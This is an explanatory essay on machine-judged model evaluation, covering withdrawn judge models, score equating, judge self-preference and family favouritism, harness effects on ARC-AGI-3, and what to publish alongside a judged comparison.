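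### When nobody can run the judge any more

Sonnet 4 had finished marking the Portuguese essays but hadn't started the English ones, so the audit has no English marks from it. Sunkavalli also couldn't test whether Sonnet 4 had memorised any of the essays, a test the audit ran on the other 11 judges.

When a judge model is withdrawn, its old scores remain, but nobody can score a new system on the same scale. If researchers later suspect that the judge favoured long answers, they can look for a pattern in its old verdicts but can't test it on shortened answers. They also can't use its measured error rates to correct scores from the judge that replaces it.

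TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has lost its original judges. They were versions of OpenAI's model Curie that the benchmark's creators had trained to grade answers, and OpenAI had taken Curie down by February 8, 2024, according to *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, the Hugging Face page for a replacement judge. AllenAI trained two replacements from Meta's open model Llama 2 7B, one to grade truthfulness and one to grade informativeness. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multi truth judge* describes another judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that grades truthfulness in five languages. Two TruthfulQA scores from different years may therefore come from different judges, which may explain part of the gap between them.

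### Keeping or replacing the old scale

Outsiders can keep their own copy of a judge only if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files. With an archived copy, they can grade new systems years later and test the judge for biases that nobody suspected at first. They also need the prompt, the software and the numerical precision. Featherless, a hosting company, lists the replacement truthfulness judge in an 8-bit format (*allenai/truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, 2024), and rounding a model's numbers to fit such a format could change some close verdicts. An archived judge also does not improve as the systems it grades get better.

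Storing the verdicts is much cheaper and works with any judge. It lets other researchers recalculate the score, look for errors and compare the old judge with a new one. Sunkavalli published the output of all 110,571 requests, which had cost about $460. Stored verdicts can't be used to grade a new system. Storing the answers too makes the verdicts much more useful, because a new judge can then grade the same answers.

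Suppose the old judge gave system A 62%, and after its withdrawal a new judge gives system B 60%. These scores can't be compared directly because they come from different judges. If the new judge gives A's stored answers 55%, B leads by five points on the new scale. Regrading doesn't require access to the old judge. For a ranking, the simplest remedy is to regrade every system's stored answers with the new judge, though this can change the published order.

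Sometimes people need the old scale itself, for example to follow students' marks over several years. The new judge appears to be seven points stricter, so B might have scored 67% under the old one. This assumes that the two judges differ as much on B's answers as on A's, which may be false, since a judge's error rates can vary from system to system. For marks on a scale, linear equating also adjusts for how widely each judge spreads its marks:

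linked mark = μᵣ + (σᵣ/σₙ)(x − μₙ)

Here x is the new judge's mark, and μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of its marks on a shared set of essays. The reference marks, with mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ, can be either the old judge's or human markers' scores for the same essays.

Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to adjust the judges' scores. A simple shift in the average reduced the judges' typical error from 191 to 160 points, and linear equating reduced it to 154. In a simulation where a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, students who hadn't changed appeared to get 133 points worse. Adjusting each version with 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulations.

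Linking corrects averages much better than individual marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's original scores. After a shift based on 100 essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the students would still have received the wrong result.

### If only one judge finds a difference

If one judge ranks system A above system B and three others don't, the result probably reflects that judge's taste, because other competent judges should be able to see a real difference in quality. Generalising from a narrow set of judges is similarly risky. An earlier version of JudgeSense tested three Anthropic models and concluded that sensitivity to wording depends more on the task than on the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues later tested 25 judges, found that the differences between judges were about as large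 as those between tasks, and withdrew the claim.

A judge that is alone in flagging an error may be right. When Shah and colleagues gave judges both standards and no record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations and Gemma 4 26B caught 13. Gemini found at least ten real errors that Gemma missed, and a rule requiring both judges to agree would have discarded those findings. Agreement among judges doesn't prove they are right, since different models often make the same mistakes.

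The judges may also disagree less than it seems. If A leads by 3 points under one judge and by 1 point under another, each with a margin of error of 2 points, only the first lead is statistically significant. But the leads differ by only 2 points, and if the judges graded separate samples of questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.8 points, so there is no good evidence that the judges disagree.

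When judges do disagree, a majority vote is a poor way to decide which is right. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them, yet in the first run the GPT-4.1 judge gave a decisive win to the failing program. Claude and Gemini chose the working one, and so did GPT-4.1 when Yorke repeated the original setup three months later. The majority was right in this case, but we know that only because Yorke ran the programs.

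A result that holds under one judge is good evidence about the two systems if human labels or another independent check shows that the judge can detect the difference in question. Without such a check, the result only shows how that judge grades them. A judge that has passed such a check deserves more weight than several that haven't, even if they all disagree with it.

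## When is a machine-judged comparison fair, and what should be published with it?

Passing a check against human labels doesn't make a judge fair. A judge can be right about most answers and still make its mistakes mainly at one developer's expense. By contrast, a judge that takes five points off every system's score is inaccurate but gives nobody an advantage. A fair comparison should meet five criteria:

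1. The systems run under the same conditions.
2. The judge makes errors at the same rates for each of them.
3. The judge has no tie to any of them.
4. Features that have nothing to do with the construct don't change its verdicts.
5. Those who receive the grades can inspect the result and contest it.

Few comparisons will meet all five, partly because the criteria can conflict.

### Two meanings of "the same conditions"

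ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much conditions can matter even when a program, rather than a judge, computes the scores. It gives models unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of moves they need with the number people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups, or harnesses, for running a model. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other adds memory features that the developer designed for its own model. With OpenAI's features, the model keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The choice of setup seems to decide which of two models from November 2026 comes out ahead:

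| | Standard setup | Developer's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard scores come from two posts that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The other scores are in ARC Prize's results table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from an adapted setup. Claude's 97.7% presumably did too, since it is far above the standard score.

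OpenAI had objected to the official setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that tests should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

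The right setup depends on the claim. If a customer will use each model with its developer's software, the second column is more informative. The first is better for comparing what models can do through one shared interface, but its scores may partly reflect how well each model suits that interface. Letting developers supply their own software rewards those who can afford to build it. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmark competition already concentrates prestige and trust in well-funded laboratories, at the expense of smaller ones.

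Comparing one model's score on an adapted setup with another's on the official setup is a mistake, whichever setup one prefers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on that setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. Of the 92-point difference between 7.8% and 99.9%, 55 points remain when both models use the official setup, and the other 37 come from changing the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day of its launch.

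Conditions also include how much reasoning a model may do. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%.

### Does a judge favour its relatives?

If a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system, it will rank the systems correctly, apart from sampling error. Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking, as they did for the system whose long answers the judge misgraded. One possible cause is a connection between the judge and a system.

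In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for favouritism among four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own answers, because each family's answers came from a different model than its judge.

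The usual way to look for favouritism is to compare how often a judge supports its own family with how often it supports the others. This confuses favouritism with quality. If Qwen writes the best answers, a perfectly fair Qwen judge will often choose Qwen. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives family c as

P(j,c) = ½ + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the family's general strength and γ_jc is any extra support from that particular judge. With four families, the usual statistic for family f works out at (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), so it rises with the quality of the family's answers. They instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge, comparing the support a family gets from its own judge with the average it gets from the other three. This gives (4/3)γ_ff, and the quality term drops out.

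| | Support from its own family's judge | Average from the other three | Usual statistic | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

(The lifts come from unrounded figures.) Qwen's and Yi's judges gave models from their own families the same advantage. The usual statistic makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because Yi's weaker answers hid the advantage. Across the four families, that statistic correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the answers.

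The average lift was 6.7 points. Awuni and colleagues note that this is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in a recent AlpacaEval top ten, though the two quantities aren't the same. Having one judge related to a candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Quality differences that the method missed could still explain part of the lift, but the lift hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for two people's verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. The models are a few years old, and none is a closed commercial model.

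Familiarity may partly explain the effect of model family. The judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each token (roughly, a word) in answers from their own model family as in answers from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect.

The order of the answers was a separate problem. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. If order had no effect and a judge picked a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts would differ in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which can't exceed half. Gemma's verdicts differed in 78.8% of pairs, so position must often have determined them. The researchers gave each side half a win in such cases, which cancels the effect of position but also hides any real favouritism in those pairs.

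Gemma's results show how two of the criteria can conflict. A panel with one judge per family ensures that no candidate has more judges from its own family than the others, but here it would give a quarter of the votes to Gemma, which mostly picks whatever comes first.

### Judges that prefer other models' work

A model doesn't always favour its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. For each model they calculated

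self-preference = (how often it picks its own answer in both orders) − (how often it picks a given outside answer in both orders when neither is its own)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Even models from the same company differed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at +22.6 points and DeepSeek-R1 at −9.7, so nobody could correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

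Two other machine judges decided which answers were equally good, and their scores for the same answers correlated at only 0.66. On deliberately hard cases, human experts agreed with their classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. If the two judges underrated LongCat's answers, LongCat may have been right to prefer its own. It would help to check, as Awuni and colleagues did, whether other judges chose those answers as often.

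Yang and colleagues also say that their baseline removes general style preferences, which seems wrong. The baseline counts each pair of outside answers both ways round, so a preference for bulleted lists, for example, cancels out there, but not when the judge's own answer is the one with the bullets. The measure therefore combines self-preference with a preference for features that a model's own answers happen to have. Either would be unfair to competitors if those features don't make an answer better. Having the judge compare the answers on five separate qualities and take the majority verdict reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

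A judge can also favour a competitor because of that competitor's training data. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the answers and the data used in later training affect self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a related risk, that a judge might favour models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these copies, called students, against one another.

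Their score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average that the two judges in a pair give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this with the equivalent figure for Gemini's student. These are the results for copies of the smaller model, Mistral 7B:

| Pair of judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
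|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |

The score can't show which judge in a pair is responsible. In a contest between two students, one's gain is the other's loss, so a single biased judge can raise the figures for both judges. Gemini might favour its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama might prefer similar answers. The effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge. A ban on judges from a competitor's family would miss this kind of link, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on.

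Organisations that run evaluations can also have ties to the laboratories whose models they test. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, then used it to advertise its model o3. The benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize may also accept donations from AI laboratories, but it discloses them and gives donors no say over testing. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about its results.

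### Ignoring what doesn't matter and noticing what does

A judge could meet the fourth criterion perfectly by giving every answer the same verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity to meaning, the share of meaningful edits that change it.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. Reordering the sentence doesn't change what it claims, but writing "all basins" makes the claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it more confident. One model made the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people, who didn't know which version was edited, decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more than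 the evidence allowed. Seven judges from other model families then graded the 342 edits whose intended effect the people had confirmed.

On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to meaningful edits, changing its verdict after 56.1% of them, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 9.3%. Verdicts changed more often when an edit broadened a claim (38.3%) than when it made a claim more confident (26.2%), and least often when it removed a hedge (21.0%). Such a judge would be unfair to a system that states its uncertainty carefully, since a competitor could overstate the same evidence without losing marks.

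Some of this insensitivity comes from keeping verdicts stable under harmless edits. The judges gave marks on a scale, and Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. With a less strict cut-off, the judges would have detected more meaningful edits, but more harmless edits would also have changed the verdict.

The invariance figure also leaves out length, the best-known irrelevant feature. The annotators couldn't agree on whether added explanation changed a claim, so the researchers dropped both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence. Some of the padding had also changed the meaning, because phrases such as "as is well known" assert something that the evidence may not support.

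Human labels can hide this problem when developers use them to choose a judge. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers kept the better answer from being the longer one. This introduced the opposite bias, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A judge biased toward short answers would therefore score too high on that benchmark.

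### When the judge marks pupils' writing

The same criteria apply when a judge marks pupils, but a single wrong verdict then matters to a person even if the average is right. Identical conditions may also be unfair, which is why many exams give extra time to pupils with dyslexia. Whether spelling should affect the mark depends on what the test measures, so it should count in a test of written English but probably not in a test of historical argument. Pupils competing for the same places also need to be marked by the same version of the judge, since one update in Sunkavalli's audit lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000.

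Judges might also favour text they can easily predict, which could raise the marks of a pupil whose prose resembles a chatbot's and lower those of one who writes in a regional dialect. Awuni and colleagues studied only models' answers, so schools would need to test this on pupils' essays.

Even equal error rates don't make every kind of treatment equal. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of deserving pupils and 90% of undeserving ones in two schools with 1,000 pupils each:

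| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who deserve to pass | 800 | 400 |
| Deserving pupils who fail | 80 | 40 |
| Undeserving pupils who fail | 180 | 540 |
| Share of fails that are mistakes | 31% | 7% |

A fail is much less trustworthy in the first school, even though the judge has the same error rates in both. As long as the judge sometimes fails deserving pupils, fails can be equally trustworthy in these two schools only if its error rates differ between them.

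Appeals can create a further inequality. In both schools, 10% of deserving pupils fail. If 60% of them appeal in one school and 20% in the other, and every appeal succeeds, the rates fall to 4% and 8%, so the fifth criterion has undermined the second. Pupils should still be able to appeal, preferably to someone who hasn't seen the judge's mark. The examiners should also re-mark a random sample from each school to find mistakes that nobody reported, including undeserved passes.

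AI developers similarly have much more reason to question a low score than a high one. OpenAI could trace its poor result on ARC-AGI-3 to two settings because the official software and game logs were public. A small laboratory might lack the staff or money to do the same. GPT-6 Astra's published runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, although ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000. That limit may predate games this long. Anyone can spot the inconsistency because ARC Prize publishes both the policy and the costs.

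However, letting everyone inspect a whole test can damage it, because developers could train on the questions. ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks private, publishes others together with the models' outputs, and has three outside academics review its methods. This is a reasonable compromise, but developers must trust the results on the private tasks without being able to check them fully.

### What to publish with a score

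Publication matters more when scores have legal consequences. Branford and Kraft point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that the results help determine which systems can go on the market.

The table below lists what readers need in order to check a machine-judged comparison. It uses an invented example in which three customer-support systems, A, B and C, each answer the same 1,000 questions, and a judge, J, passes or fails every answer.

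| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge, version and settings | J, version of 15 September 2026, temperature zero |
| Full prompt | The complete text, including the rubric and all reference answers |
| Conditions | One attempt per question, with each developer's recommended settings |
| Ties | J's maker built none of the systems. The developers of A and C say they used none of J's output in training. B's developer did not answer. |
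| Stored answers and verdicts | All 3,000 answers, with J's 9,000 verdicts from three runs |
| Reruns | 4% of verdicts changed between two runs. No system's score moved by more than 1 point. |
| Second judge | K, from another company, passed 75% of A's answers, 76% of B's and 57% of C's |
| Edits in both directions | J changed its verdict on 2 of 50 reformatted answers. It failed 41 of 50 good answers after the team planted an error. |
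| Human labels | Two support specialists labelled 200 random answers from each system without seeing J's verdicts. A third settled disagreements. |
| Surface-only check | A program that saw only length and layout matched 69% of the labels. J matched 86%. |
| Challenges | B's developer found a wrong reference answer. The team corrected it and regraded all three systems. |

The scores then need a correction from the human labels, an interval, and a statement of which ranks are too close to call:

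| | J's pass rate on the 800 unlabelled answers | Correction from the 200 labels | Corrected score (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | −6 points | 73% (67–79%) | 1–2 |
| B | 74% | −1 point | 73% (67–79%) | 1–2 |
| C | 60% | −2 points | 58% (52–64%) | 3 |

J disagreed with the labels on 14% of each system's answers, so its agreement rate doesn't reveal any unequal treatment. But J passed 20 bad answers and failed 8 good ones among A's 200 labelled answers, compared with 15 and 13 for B. These errors account for A's five-point lead in the raw scores. The margin of error on the difference between A and B is about 8 points, so the data don't show which is better. C is 15 points behind both, well outside the margin.

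For pairwise comparisons, Awuni and colleagues would also publish how often the judge changed its choice when the order of the pair was reversed, and how the results differ with another mix of judges.

Most of this takes little work, because the team already has the prompt, the version and the verdicts, and can easily rerun a judge. Labelling takes the most work. If two people each label the same 600 answers at five minutes an answer, they will spend about 100 hours in total. A team that can't spare that time should still publish everything else, and should present the ranking as J's, without claiming that it shows which system gives customers better answers.
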